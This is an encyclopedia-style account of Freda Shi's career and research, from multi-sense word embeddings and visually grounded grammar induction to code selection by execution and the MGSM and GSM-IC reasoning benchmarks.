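# Freda (Haoyue) Shi: career and research from Peking University and TTIC to Waterloo

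## Education and appointments, 2014 to 2026

Freda Shi (石昊悦) is a computational linguist at the University of Waterloo in Ontario, Canada, where she is an assistant professor of computer science. She is also a faculty member of the Vector Institute, an AI research institute in Toronto, and holds a Canada CIFAR AI Chair, a publicly funded research award. She published as Haoyue Shi until about 2021. Much of her work concerns how a machine can learn the structure of a language without labels for that structure.

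Computational linguistics, the study of human language with computers, overlaps heavily with natural language processing, the engineering of systems that translate, answer questions or write. In a 2025 University of Waterloo interview, *Meet Freda Shi, a computer scientist who advances grounded language learning*, Shi described using language models (systems trained to predict text) to study linguistics, and using linguistics to improve the models' performance and make them easier to interpret.

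Shi's research statement, *Learning Language Structures through Grounding Signals and Beyond*, distinguishes two kinds of language structure, syntax and meaning, using three short sentences. "There is a cat meowing" and "A cat is meowing" have the same meaning but different syntax, while "A dog is eating" has the syntax of the second and a different meaning. Syntax is often written as a constituency parse, a tree that shows how words group into phrases and phrases into larger phrases. Shi (2023) gives the example "A cat is standing on the lawn" in her lecture slides, *Learning Syntactic Structures from Visually Grounded Text and Speech*. In that sentence, "the lawn" is a phrase inside the larger phrase "on the lawn". Linguists can draw such trees by hand, but the work is expensive, and people learn their first language without anyone showing them a tree.

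Grounding means connecting language to something outside the text, usually what the words describe. A photograph of a cat doesn't mark phrase boundaries, but it hints that "a cat" belongs together, because the two words jointly match something in the picture. Researchers call training on such indirect signals, instead of hand-made labels, distant supervision. Shi uses "grounding" more broadly than most. *Learning Language Structures through Grounding* (Shi, 2025) counts images, the results of running a program and other languages as possible grounds. Including other languages stretches the word a little, since a German translation lies outside the English text but hardly outside language. In her usage, the term comes close to meaning distant supervision from any reliable source.

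### Peking University

Shi's interest in computing goes back to a high school informatics olympiad, according to TTIC's *Student Highlight*, a profile from her doctoral years. She received her bachelor's degree in Intelligence Science and Technology from Peking University in 2018, with a minor in sociology. In the Waterloo interview, she said that Ludwig Wittgenstein's biography and writings on language convinced her that she wanted to work between computer science and linguistics. She credited him with joining linguistics to philosophy and said that people before him thought of language more as a toolkit, though Wittgenstein himself compared words to tools in a toolbox.

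Her first research was on words with several senses. Programs commonly represent a word as a vector, a list of numbers learned from the contexts in which the word occurs, so that words with similar uses get similar vectors. A single vector for "bank" blends the riverside with the financial institution. Multi-sense models therefore learn one vector per sense, but they are so sensitive to context that they often split one sense into several. A model might learn one "Sunday" from sports pages and another from church notices. Shi, Li and Hu (2016) studied this in *Real Multi-Sense or Pseudo Multi-Sense* while Shi was an undergraduate, and the problem became the subject of her thesis under Junfeng Hu.

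The thesis, *On Multi-Sense Word Embeddings via Matrix Factorization and Transformation* (Shi, 2018), proposes three ways to detect a false split. One consults an outside knowledge base. Another compares the neighbours of two vectors, since two versions of a word with much the same neighbours probably share a meaning. The third uses principal component analysis, a standard way to find the few directions along which a set of vectors varies most. Removing the false senses also improved the vectors' performance in other tasks. *Understanding and Improving Multi-Sense Word Embeddings via Extended Robust Principal Component Analysis* (Shi, Sun and Hu, 2018) develops the third method further, applying it to pairs of senses to identify the real ones as well as the false. The thesis won a Best Dissertation Award, and her homepage, *Freda Shi*, lists seven other papers from 2016 to 2018, on subjects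 ranging from cardiovascular risk to working out where an online video was filmed.

### A test of parse trees

The undergraduate result that bears most on her later work came from an internship at the AI laboratory of ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. Many language systems of the time began with an encoder, a network that turns a sentence into one vector for a second network to use. A plain LSTM encoder processes the words in order. A tree-based encoder follows a tree, merging neighbouring words and phrases two at a time until one vector remains. Researchers had earlier used parse trees in such encoders, obtained better scores, and attributed the improvement to syntax.

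In *On Tree-Based Neural Sentence Modeling*, Shi, Zhou and colleagues (2018) tested whether that credit was deserved by keeping the encoder and changing the tree. One version used constituency parses, and another used trees the network had learned to choose for the task. Three more used trees that ignored grammar. The balanced tree splits the sentence in half, then splits each half in half, and so on. The left-branching tree merges the first two words and then adds one word at a time, and the right-branching tree does the same starting from the end.

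The team ran every encoder on ten tasks, five times each, and averaged the results. The table gives the scores for the generally stronger version of each tree encoder, in which an LSTM first processes the sentence in both directions and its outputs form the bottom layer of the tree. The first seven rows show accuracy as a percentage, and the last three show BLEU scores, which measure overlap with a reference text.

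| Task | Parse tree | Learned tree | Balanced | Left-branching | Right-branching | No tree (two-way LSTM) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topic | 92.0 | 91.8 | 92.1 | 91.2 | 91.9 | 91.7 |
| Review, positive or negative | 88.0 | 88.1 | 87.8 | 87.6 | 87.9 | 87.8 |
| Review, one to five stars | 49.6 | 49.7 | 49.7 | 48.9 | 49.4 | 49.2 |
| Encyclopedia category | 98.8 | 98.7 | 98.8 | 98.6 | 98.7 | 98.7 |
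| Relation between two nouns | 68.6 | 69.2 | 69.6 | 67.7 | 68.7 | 67.4 |
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 82.8 | 82.9 | 82.6 | 82.8 | 82.8 | 82.8 |
| Missing conjunction | 53.4 | 53.7 | 54.0 | 53.3 | 53.5 | 53.3 |
| Paraphrase | 20.4 | 20.5 | 20.5 | 20.6 | 20.9 | 20.2 |
| English–Chinese translation | 22.2 | 22.3 | 22.3 | 21.6 | 23.1 | 21.3 |
| Reproducing the input sentence | 72.9 | 75.3 | 76.0 | 72.9 | 80.4 | 67.0 |

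The balanced tree beats the parse tree on seven tasks, ties on one and loses on two. Most of those margins are a few tenths of a point, and the averages are given without the spread between runs, so it would be risky to conclude from the classification results that trivial trees are better. It is quite safe to say that a tree with no grammar in it does about as well as a parse tree. The gaps are large on reproducing the input, where grammar is plainly not what helps.

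Shi and her co-authors argued that the balanced tree, though trivial, works because it is shallow. In a sentence of 32 words, every word is five merges from the top of a balanced tree, whereas the first word is 31 merges from the top of a left-branching tree, and information can degrade at each merge. To test this explanation, they generated random trees by repeatedly splitting groups of words, either in half, with probability ρ, or by separating a single word from the rest. Setting ρ to 0 gives the left-branching tree, and setting it to 1 gives the balanced one. On all three tasks tested (noun relations, translation and reproducing the input), scores tended to rise as ρ rose and the trees got shallower. The balanced tree's lead over the plain LSTM also grew with sentence length, as expected if depth is the cause.

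The right-branching tree is as deep as the left-branching one, so its success on the three writing tasks needs another explanation. The network that writes the output works from left to right, and an early mistake spoils what comes after it, so the opening words of the input matter most. A right-branching tree happens to put those words nearest the top. The authors measured how much each word $w$ contributes to the sentence vector $s$ by adding up the sizes of the derivatives of one with respect to the other:

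$$J(s,w)=\sum_{i,j}\left|\frac{\partial s_i}{\partial w_j}\right|$$

In the right-branching and balanced encoders, words at the beginning of the sentence contributed most. In the left-branching encoder and the plain LSTM, the last two words also contributed heavily. The pattern held when the team retrained the same encoder from different random starting points, with word-by-word contributions correlating at 0.92 or more on average.

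Trees were not always necessary either. Self-attention (a learned weighting of all the words) raised the plain LSTM's score on the noun-relation task from 67.4 to 72.5, matching the balanced tree with self-attention. But it lowered the LSTM's score on reproducing the input from 67.0 to 60.4.

Shi and colleagues said they did not consider parse trees useless. They cited a study by Terra Blevins and others in which networks learned syntax implicitly from their tasks, which would make an explicit tree redundant. Where a dataset came without parses, an automatic parser supplied them, and such parsers make mistakes on text like Amazon reviews. The results could therefore reflect either unhelpful grammar or bad parses. The experiment still gave reason to doubt that a better score proves syntax caused the improvement.

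### Doctoral years in Chicago

By August 2018, when that paper appeared, Shi had moved to the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago (TTIC), a small private graduate institute for computer science on the University of Chicago campus. Her research there shifted from using trees as input to discovering them. In her third year, she was working on unsupervised parsing, which aims to find a language's syntax without a treebank, the collection of hand-annotated trees that a conventional parser learns from.

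Karen Livescu and Kevin Gimpel jointly advised Shi. In TTIC's *Student Alumni Highlight*, she recalled that they met her scattered ideas with smiles and constructive comments, "no matter how crazy they seemed". They also told her to always keep an outline of the thesis in mind, which she says kept her focused. She singled out David McAllester's course on the fundamentals of deep learning for connecting what she knew as a practitioner to the underlying mathematics. She has used part of the course in her own teaching at Waterloo.

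Shi held a Google PhD Fellowship from 2021 to 2024, according to the Vector Institute's *Freda Shi*. Meta Research's *Announcing the recipients of the 2021 Facebook Fellowship awards* (2021) lists her as one of two finalists in natural language processing, behind two winners. Facebook received 2,163 applications that year and awarded 26 fellowships across all fields. The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), whose annual meeting is one of the main conferences in natural language processing, nominated papers of hers for its best paper award in 2019, 2021 and 2024. The 2019 paper was on learning grammar from captioned images.

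She spent her last two terms as a visiting student in Roger Levy's group at MIT. Levy works on psycholinguistics, the study of how people process language, and Shi says he inspired her own move in that direction. Her dissertation, *Learning Language Structures through Grounding* (Shi, 2024), brings together her work on learning from images, program results and other languages. TTIC named it a Thesis of Distinction.

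Shi surely received her doctorate in 2024. She and TTIC both give that year, and she posted her thesis in June 2024. *Freda Shi*, an entry in an online database of computer science authors, gives 2023. The error may come from her affiliations, since she already listed Waterloo beside TTIC on slides from October 2023, when she was still a student.

### Waterloo, the Vector Institute and the chair

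Shi had done several internships in industry by the time she finished, but she told TTIC that she chose academia for the flexibility and freedom of its research. Mentoring has since become one of the most rewarding parts of the job for her. "If I could choose, I'd be a student forever," she joked, adding that she now gets to support students who remind her of herself a few years earlier.

She started at Waterloo as a tenure-track assistant professor in July 2024 and set up a research group, the CompLING Lab. She received both the Vector post and the chair on 24 September. The University of Waterloo's announcement, *Freda Shi and Victor Zhong appointed Canada CIFAR AI Chairs* (2024), reported three new chairs in that round, two of them at Waterloo, and a total of 132 in Canada.

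Vector, Amii in Edmonton and Mila in Montreal are Canada's three national AI institutes. They are the hubs of the Pan-Canadian AI Strategy, which the federal government funds and CIFAR, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, helps to run. The chairs are the strategy's way of recruiting researchers to Canada and keeping those already there. Researchers hold a chair in addition to a university job. CIFAR describes it as long-term, dedicated funding for the holder's research and for training students. *CIFAR welcomes new and renewed Canada CIFAR AI Chairs* (Brooks, 2025) gives the term as five years.

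Davidson (2026), in *Government of Canada and CIFAR announce $24M investment in top AI Talent*, reported 42 appointments and renewals in the latest round, in May 2026, which brought the total to 143 chairs. The $24 million averages about $570,000 per appointment or renewal, or a little over $110,000 a year, though individual awards may well differ. Shi was not on the list, as would be expected two years into a five-year term.

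Her term should run until 2029. Hemmadi (2026) reported in *Canada's AI research program names final batch of professors* that the May round had used up the programme's money, so it is less clear what will happen after her term. CIFAR and the three institutes had asked for another $186 million to extend the chairs to 2036, but the government had not yet agreed.

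## Doctoral research: learning grammar from images and captions

When Shi began working on unsupervised parsing in Chicago, most such parsers learned only from text, using patterns in which words occur together. In *Visually Grounded Neural Syntax Acquisition*, Shi, Mao and colleagues (2019) gave their parser a photograph with each sentence. Shi and Jiayuan Mao, then at Tsinghua University, contributed equally to the work.

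The model, called the Visually Grounded Neural Syntax Learner (VG-NSL), draws on semantic bootstrapping, Steven Pinker's 1984 proposal that children first learn what words and phrases mean and then use those meanings to work out the syntax. VG-NSL gets meaning from the photograph, which provides clues about which words belong together.

### How the model builds a tree

Take the caption "a white cat on the lawn", an example from the paper. VG-NSL starts with a vector for each of the six words. A small neural network gives a score $s_j$ to each of the five neighbouring pairs, and the model turns the scores into probabilities:

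$$\Pr[j]=\frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}}$$

With made-up scores of 2 for "white cat", 1 for "the lawn" and 0 for the other three pairs, the model would pick "white cat" 56% of the time and "the lawn" 21%. It then adds the chosen pair's two vectors, rescales the sum to length one, and treats the result as a single unit, which leaves five units and four pairs to score. After five merges the whole caption is one unit, and the merges together form the tree.

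Picking at random lets the model try different trees during training. The model uses the photograph to separate good merges from bad ones. An image network, already trained to recognise objects, turns the photograph into a vector, and a learned mapping puts that vector in the same space as the phrase vectors. The match $m$ between a phrase and an image is the cosine of the angle between their vectors. Training raises the match between each phrase and its own photograph until it exceeds the match for mismatched pairs by a set margin.

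Shi and colleagues then defined the concreteness of a phrase $z$ from the caption of image $v_i$:

$$\text{concrete}(z,v_i)=\sum_{k\neq i,\,p}\big[m(z,v_i)-m(c_{k,p},v_i)-\delta'\big]_+ +\sum_{k\neq i}\big[m(z,v_i)-m(z,v_k)-\delta'\big]_+$$

Here $c_{k,p}$ is a phrase from another image's caption, $\delta'$ is a fixed margin, and $[\cdot]_+$ turns negative values into zero. The first sum compares how well "white cat" fits this photograph with how well, say, "red bus" does. The second compares how well "white cat" fits this photograph with how well it fits a photograph of a bus. "White cat" should score high on both, while "on the" fits most photographs about equally badly and scores close to zero.

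Each merge receives a reward equal to the concreteness of the phrase it creates, and a standard reinforcement learning rule makes merges with higher rewards more likely. Training alternates between improving the matches and improving the merges. After training, the parser needs no images and merges the highest-scoring pair at each step.

Now suppose the merges have produced "a white cat", "on" and "the lawn". The photograph doesn't settle whether "on" belongs with the cat or the lawn, since both are visible. English grammar does, because English is largely head-initial: a preposition comes before the phrase it governs. The authors built this into the reward $r$ for joining a left-hand unit to a right-hand one:

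$$r'=\frac{r}{\lambda\cdot\text{abstract}(\text{right-hand unit})+1}$$

The abstractness score is the reverse of the concreteness score, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Joining "a white cat" to "on" reduces the reward because the word on the right is abstract. Joining "on" to "the lawn" reduces it much less. The model therefore learns to form "on the lawn" first and then attach it to "a white cat". The researchers built in this bias based on English, and they noted that it would not suit a head-final language such as Japanese.

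### Results on captions

The training data were 82,783 photographs from MSCOCO, a collection of everyday scenes with five captions each. The team tested the model on captions of another 1,000 photographs, using parses from Benepar, a conventional supervised parser, as the answer key. Benepar scored 95.65 on 50 captions that the team had parsed by hand, so the answer key is good, though not perfect.

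The usual score for a parser is F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of predicted phrases that are correct) and recall (the share of correct phrases that the parser finds). In an example from Shi's thesis, the correct tree has five phrases and the predicted tree has four, with three in common. Precision is therefore 3/4, recall is 3/5, and F1 is 2/3.

The main baselines were PRPN and ON-LSTM, two networks that learn trees as a by-product of predicting text. Another baseline repeatedly merged the most concrete neighbours, using an existing estimate by Jack Hessel and others of how concrete each word is. In the table, the four columns after the parser's name give recall for each type of phrase, and the last gives the F1 between trees from different training runs of the same model.

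| Parser | Noun phrases | Verb phrases | Prepositional phrases | Adjective phrases | F1 | Agreement between runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random trees | 47.3 | 10.5 | 17.3 | 33.5 | 27.1 | 32.4 |
| Right-branching trees | 32.2 | 23.4 | 18.7 | 14.4 | 22.9 | – |
| ON-LSTM | 74.4 | 11.8 | 41.3 | 44.0 | 45.5 | 69.3 |
| PRPN | 72.8 | 33.0 | 61.6 | 35.4 | 52.5 | 60.3 |
| Word concreteness, with head-initial bias | 72.5 | 34.4 | 65.8 | 26.2 | 52.9 | – |
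| VG-NSL | 79.6 | 26.2 | 42.0 | 22.0 | 50.4 | 87.1 |
| VG-NSL, with head-initial bias | 74.6 | 32.5 | 66.5 | 21.7 | 53.3 | 90.2 |

VG-NSL scored highest, but its 0.8-point lead over PRPN was small compared with the standard deviation of 2.6 in PRPN's score across runs. Without the head-initial bias, VG-NSL scored below PRPN. The bias helped mainly with prepositional phrases. On adjective phrases, VG-NSL did worse than random trees with or without the bias.

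The evidence that images help is stronger for stability and data efficiency. Five runs of VG-NSL from different random starting points produced much the same trees, unlike runs of the text-only models. With a fifth of the training data, VG-NSL also matched PRPN trained on all of it. Its concreteness values for the 100 most frequent words correlated at 0.71 with human ratings.

The authors also chose their settings without using any correct trees, by keeping the versions whose runs agreed most. For the model without the bias, this gave an F1 of 50.4, against 47.7 when they chose by how well the model matched images to captions. They did not tune PRPN and ON-LSTM this way because it would have taken too much computation, so the comparison with those models is a little uneven.

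The team repeated the experiment on a smaller collection, Multi30K, with 29,000 training images and one caption per image in each language. With the bias, VG-NSL scored 38.7 in English, 38.3 in German and 38.1 in French. ON-LSTM tied it in English but scored 34.9 in German and 27.7 in French. Its results also varied more, with standard deviations of up to 12.7 points, compared with at most 0.6 for VG-NSL. All three languages normally put prepositions before their nouns, so the experiment was a fairly easy test of how well the method generalizes across languages.

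### What the images taught

In *What is Learned in Visually Grounded Neural Syntax Acquisition*, Kojima, Averbuch-Elor and colleagues (2020) simplified the model to see which parts it needed. They kept the image reward and the merging procedure, but cut the representation of each word from 512 numbers to two or even one. They replaced the scoring network with a weighted sum, or with a fixed average that had no learned parameters. They represented a merged phrase by the average of its parts' numbers, or by the larger one.

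Their best variant keeps one number $x$ per word, gives a phrase the larger number of its two parts, and scores a pair by

$$\frac{x_{\text{left}}+20\,x_{\text{right}}}{21}$$

For example, "cat" might have the value 0.9, "lawn" 0.8, "white" 0.5, "a" and "the" 0.1, and "on" 0 (again, made-up numbers). "White cat" has the highest score, 0.88, so it merges first. "A" then joins "white cat" at 0.86, and "the" joins "lawn" at 0.77. "On" scores 0.76 with "the lawn" but only 0.04 with "a white cat", so it joins "the lawn". The parser produces the correct tree using only one number for each word.

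This variant scored 57.5, compared with 54.9 for the original when Kojima and colleagues retrained it under the same conditions. Both used the head-initial bias, word vectors pre-trained on other text, and a change to the image vectors that Shi's team had suggested. Most of the other simple variants roughly matched the original. The winning variant relied heavily on weighting the right-hand unit. With equal weights, its score dropped to 49.7, and its recall of prepositional phrases fell from 72.3 to 38.3.

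The researchers found that the numbers the reduced models had learned mainly separated nouns from everything else. "Giraffe" and "elephant" ranked as highly concrete, and "chart" and "spot" ranked low. The values from one single-number variant correlated at 0.94 with the original model's concreteness estimates.

They then replaced every noun in the test captions with the most concrete one, turning "girl holding a picture" into "elephant holding an elephant". The original's score rose from 54.6 to 60.2, and the simple variant's from 55.0 to 62.9, although a parser that relied on the meanings of particular nouns should have done worse. Part of that gain comes from outside help, since someone has to tell the program which words are nouns. In one setting, the original's score fell by 3.4 points when the chosen noun was "herd" but rose by 6.2 when it was "cat", which was chosen after the researchers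 excluded one problematic run. Overall, the test is good evidence that many of VG-NSL's mistakes came from failing to recognize nouns.

The practical claim of 2019 still holds, that photographs and captions are enough to train a decent parser of captions without hand-drawn trees. The stronger claim, that the model learned syntax from images, does not hold in any interesting form. The model learned from the images which words name visible things, and much of the rest came from the merging procedure and a rule about English word order. The 2019 results already suggested this, since the crude word-concreteness baseline finished only 0.4 points behind the full model. Still, agreement between the trees built by the simple and original parsers reached 86.4 at best, compared with 92.8 between two separately trained sets of originals, so VG-NSL may have learned something more that didn't improve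 its score.

Shi released the code and helped Kojima and colleagues reproduce her results. Her thesis did not answer their critique directly, but it renamed the head-initial bias the "abstract-initial" bias, which better describes what the formula does. She justified the bias by observing that prepositions are less visually concrete than nouns. She also conceded that visual signals had not been enough to recover some kinds of phrases, especially verb phrases. By then, large language models had learned most grammatical rules from text alone, and she considered it unclear whether grounding could add anything.

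Shi's 2020 paper on supervision in "unsupervised" parsing raised a different concern, that developers can keep hand-drawn trees out of training but still use them to pick the best of many trained versions, which reintroduces supervision. Choosing by agreement between runs avoids this. Drawing on the same paper, Shi also notes in her thesis that training a second parser on the first one's output usually improves the result, and that a parser that disagrees with linguists' trees may have found a different but equally valid structure.

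She later built Struct-IoU, a measure that gives partial credit when two phrases overlap. On artificial strings of nouns and prepositions with several valid readings, a valid tree could get a lower F1 score than meaningless random trees, but valid trees consistently got higher Struct-IoU scores than random ones.

### Three sources of supervision

The thesis extends the approach from images to program execution and other languages. Its definition of grounding requires only that a second source of data help with the task and share some information with the first, meaning that the mutual information $I(X;Y)$ between the language $X$ and the ground $Y$ is above zero. The second source can be absent after training, as the photographs are for VG-NSL.

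The part on vision also includes a version of VG-NSL that learns from spoken captions, without text. It first splits the speech into words. This step tended to miss function words such as "a" and "of", which correspond to little in a picture, so the researchers inserted a short segment wherever it left a long gap in the speech. The speech model did better than both left- and right-branching trees in German, but worse than right-branching trees in English.

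Grammar-based grounded lexicon learning (G2L2), a method from 2021, uses program execution as supervision. It learns a dictionary entry for every word, whereas VG-NSL seems to have relied on little more than a word's concreteness. Each entry has a small program and a type, which determines what the word can combine with and on which side. The program for "cubes" returns the cubes in a picture, and the program for "shiny" takes a set of objects from the phrase on its right and keeps the shiny ones.

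For questions about pictures, G2L2 starts with ten candidate entries for each word. It parses the question with them, runs the resulting programs on the picture, and gives more weight to entries that lead to the right answer. Because the number of possible programs grows exponentially with sentence length, G2L2 runs the competing programs for a phrase early and replaces them with a weighted average of their results.

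Shi works through the question "How many shiny cubes are there?" for a picture of three objects. Suppose the model gives the objects probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.9 of being cubes, and 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 of being shiny. Multiplying the two probabilities for each object gives 0.08, 0.08 and 0.81, which add up to 0.97, so the answer is one.

The main result is that G2L2 could interpret new combinations of familiar words. On SCAN, a test of turning commands such as "turn left twice and run" into sequences of actions, G2L2 trained on sequences of at most 22 actions and made no mistakes on sequences of up to 48. It was also perfect on commands that used "jump" in new contexts, although the word had appeared only by itself in training. On picture questions, it learned counting from questions of up to eight words and then answered longer ones far better than four rival systems.

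These scores need some qualification because an artificial grammar generates all of SCAN's commands, and the researchers supplied the basic operations and the rules for combining words. Also, only 74 of 100 training runs reached perfect accuracy. Failed runs can be identified from their results on the training data, so the researchers could discard them and start again, but Shi says the search takes too much computation for large datasets. The other method in this part, choosing among generated programs by running them, comes from her work with Meta.

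For the third source, another language, the thesis turns to dependency parses, which link each word to the word it depends on, as "cat" depends on "sat" in "the cat sat". Substructure distribution projection, published in 2022, carries these links from English into a language with no treebank. An English parser gives the probability of every possible link, a translation system produces the sentence in the new language, and an alignment program finds which words correspond. If $P$ holds the English link probabilities and each $A$ holds the word correspondences in one direction, the projected links are

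$$\hat P = A^{\text{new}\to\text{English}}\;P\;A^{\text{English}\to\text{new}}$$

A new parser then trains on $\hat P$. Earlier methods usually copied only definite links between words that matched one to one. When German "Danke" corresponds to both words of "Thank you", such a method drops the link, whereas this projection splits the probability between the two correspondences.

Shi tested the method on Arabic, Hindi, Korean, Turkish, German, Spanish, French and Italian, using an English treebank as the only human annotation. It attached more words to the correct head than any earlier method in all eight languages, and scored highest in six when the type of link also had to be right. Keeping the many-to-one correspondences was important for Hindi, Korean and Turkish, but the method did slightly better without them on Arabic and the four European languages.

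## Work with Meta and Google: code, translation and reasoning

While she was a student at TTIC, Shi also worked for Meta and Google. According to notes on the papers' first pages, she wrote a 2021 paper on word translation and a 2022 paper on choosing computer programs as an intern at Meta's AI laboratory, which was still called Facebook AI Research at the time of the first paper. She wrote a 2022 paper on mathematics in many languages as an intern at Google Research, and a 2023 paper on irrelevant information as a student researcher at Google DeepMind. Shi was also the sixth of ten authors on the paper about InCoder, a model that writes code and fills gaps in it. Three of her co-authors had worked with her on the 2022 Meta paper.

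### Dictionaries and programs

Bilingual lexicon induction means building a dictionary between two languages automatically. Most earlier methods represented each language's words as vectors and looked for a single linear map from one set to the other. Shi, Zettlemoyer and Wang (2021), in *Bilingual Lexicon Induction via Unsupervised Bitext Construction and Word Alignment*, started from sentences instead. Their system searched Wikipedia in both languages for pairs of sentences with much the same meaning, then worked out which words in each pair corresponded. The simplest version scores a possible translation $t$ of a word $s$ by

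$$\rho(s,t)=\frac{\text{times } s \text{ and } t \text{ match one to one}}{\text{times they occur in the same sentence pair}+20}$$

The 20 added to the denominator keeps rare word pairs from scoring high by chance. Two words that occur together once and match that one time would otherwise get a perfect score, but here they get 1/21, or about 0.05. Two words that match 80 of the 100 times they occur together get 80/120, or about 0.67.

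Another version used an existing dictionary to train a small classifier. Its F1 averaged 72.4 over 12 translation directions, 14 points above the best entries in a 2020 competition. The version without a dictionary averaged 64.8. The researchers checked the output by hand and found that most of the apparent mistakes were good translations missing from the reference dictionary. ACL nominated this paper for its best paper award in 2021.

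The program-selection method in Shi's thesis comes from the 2022 Meta paper. A language model trained on code can write many programs for the same request, and often at least one is right, but the user needs to know which. In *Natural Language to Code Translation with Execution*, Shi, Fried and colleagues (2022) ran all the candidates and kept the one whose outputs agreed most with those of the others. They used OpenAI's Codex and, in their main comparison, chose among 25 programs per request.

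One of their test problems asks for a function that removes the first and last occurrence of a letter from a word. Suppose that, given "hello" and "l", three of five candidates return "heo", one returns "helo" and one crashes (made-up results). Each "heo" program disagrees with two others, while the remaining two programs each disagree with all four others. A "heo" program therefore wins, and the tie goes to the one that Codex considers most probable. In symbols, the choice from a set of programs $P$ is

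$$\hat p=\arg\min_{p\in P}\sum_{q\in P}\ell(p,q)$$

where $\ell(p,q)$ is 0 if $p$ and $q$ give the same outputs on the test inputs, and 1 otherwise. The method needs inputs to try, but nobody has to supply the correct outputs.

With this all-or-nothing measure, the selected program always comes from the largest group with identical outputs, so the method is effectively a majority vote. Self-consistency, which Xuezhi Wang and others had proposed a month earlier, does the same for written solutions by sampling several and taking the most common final answer. Shi's team described their version as minimum Bayes risk decoding, an older technique that picks the candidate with the lowest expected error. Bertsch, Xie and colleagues later showed in *It's MBR All the Way Down* (2023) that several newer ways of generating text are special cases of this technique, a connection the original papers had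 not mentioned.

The clearest gain was on Spider, a test of turning questions into database queries. Voting got 63.6% right, compared with 50.8% when Codex wrote one query by always taking the most probable next piece of text. Shi and colleagues did even better on Spider by discarding the queries that failed to run and keeping the most probable of the rest, so running the queries helped there, but comparing their results was not essential. A third dataset consisted of Bash commands, which were difficult to run safely, so the team compared the text of the commands instead.

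Choosing better among the candidates could still improve the results substantially. On all three datasets, always picking the best candidate would have beaten systems trained specifically for the task.

### School mathematics in eleven languages

At Google, Shi turned to how language models reason in words. Chain-of-thought prompting had greatly improved the models' scores on English grade-school math word problems like those in the GSM8K collection. *Language Models Are Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoners* (2022), which Shi wrote with Mirac Suzgun and ten others, tested whether the improvement carried over to other languages.

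To build the Multilingual Grade School Math benchmark (MGSM), the team had professional translators put 250 GSM8K problems into Bengali, Chinese, French, German, Japanese, Russian, Spanish, Swahili, Telugu and Thai. The translators were all native speakers and signed a promise not to use machine translation. The translation agency also checked samples for overlap with the output of popular translation programs.

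In one of the example problems, Roger has five tennis balls and buys two cans of three. A direct answer is just "11". A reasoned answer, written in either the question's language or English, includes the steps of finding that the cans hold six balls and then adding five. Another option is to translate the question with Google Translate and solve it entirely in English. The table gives the percentage of problems that GPT-3 and PaLM-540B, Google's largest language model at the time, solved in each way.

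| Way of answering | GPT-3, average | GPT-3, Swahili | PaLM-540B, average | PaLM-540B, Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directly | 11.7 | 8.8 | 18.6 | 15.6 |
| Reasoning in the question's language | 26.4 | 11.2 | 48.1 | 35.2 |
| Reasoning in English | 31.6 | 20.8 | 51.3 | 44.4 |
| Translating into English first | 45.6 | 37.6 | 55.0 | 51.2 |

The averages include the English originals, which raise them slightly. Over the ten translated languages alone, PaLM's are 18.3, 46.7, 50.1 and 54.2.

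PaLM's performance depended far more on whether it wrote out its reasoning steps than on the language it wrote them in. It also did surprisingly well in rare languages. When it reasoned in the question's language, it averaged 44.9% in the four rarest languages and 47.9% in the six more common ones other than English, even though two of the rarest, Swahili and Bengali, each made up less than 0.01% of its training text. Shi and her co-authors took this as a sign that reasoning ability may not depend mainly on how much of a language a model has seen. PaLM's results alone are limited evidence for this, since GPT-3 averaged 7.2% in the rarest languages and 34.7% in the more common ones.

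PaLM's score also depended on the language of the solved examples in the prompt. The score was 51.3% with examples in the question's language, 34.7% with only English examples, and 48.7% with examples in a mixture of six languages, even though the mixture left out several of the languages tested.

MGSM became a standard test, and the developers of Gemini, Qwen, DeepSeek and Gemma have all reported scores on it. By 2025, strong models were solving nearly all the English problems but seemed to do worse in other languages, including French. In *Mind the Gap... or Not?*, Peter, Vilar and colleagues (2025) traced most of this difference to the test itself. They worked at Google, and one of them, Markus Freitag, had helped create MGSM.

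Despite the precautions, some translations were wrong. The German version of one problem asks how many girls are in the girl scouts, while the English original asks how many are not. There were also scoring errors. French writers may write 2,000 as "2.000", which a widely used scoring program read as 2. Handling French numbers correctly raised GPT-5's French score by 10 points, and correcting the questions added another 8.4, bringing it to 98.4%. On the corrected test, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 all scored between 98% and 100% in every language.

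Those near-perfect scores partly reflect how the team made the corrections. Peter and colleagues looked for bad translations among the questions that most strong models failed, had Gemini retranslate them, and checked whether models could then solve them. If the models still failed, the team tried again or reworded questions it considered ambiguous. This process could have made some correct but hard questions easier. Still, the French and German mistakes are clear, and the strongest models have little left to gain on MGSM.

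MGSM also checks only the final answer. *Learn Globally, Speak Locally* (2025) reports that many models reason in English even when the prompt calls for another language. A small Qwen model used the question's language 99% of the time, but only 31% after further training on English solutions. Reasoning in English can still produce a correct answer, but it is a problem for someone who wants to check the steps in Telugu. On a harder set of translated competition problems, *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) attributes most errors to logic and calculation, and few to misreading the language. Tests like MGSM therefore seem to measure current models' mathematics more than their command of a language.

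### One irrelevant sentence

School problems usually contain only the facts needed to solve them, unlike most problems outside school. In *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* (2023), Shi, Xinyun Chen and colleagues added one unnecessary fact to each problem. Shi and Chen contributed equally to the study.

In one problem, Jessica is six years older than Claire, who will be 20 in two years, and the question is how old Jessica is now. Claire is 18, so Jessica is 24. The altered version adds that twenty years ago Claire's father was three times as old as Jessica, which doesn't change the answer.

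The researchers built their test, GSM-IC, from 100 GSM8K problems that at least one of their prompting methods could solve. They added irrelevant sentences to the problems, using templates filled in with different names and numbers. The sentences varied in whether they were on the problem's topic, whether they mentioned a stranger or a character's relative or neighbour, and whether their number was close in size to the others in the problem. This produced 58,052 variants, and the team checked by hand that the added sentences didn't change the answers. To limit costs, they tested a random sample of 4,000.

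They used two main scores:

$$\text{micro accuracy}=\frac{\text{variants solved}}{\text{all variants}}$$

$$\text{macro accuracy}=\frac{\text{base problems with every variant solved}}{\text{all base problems}}$$

With chain-of-thought prompting, a newer version of Codex solved 95.0% of the original problems. Its micro accuracy on the variants was 72.4%, and its macro accuracy was 6.0%.

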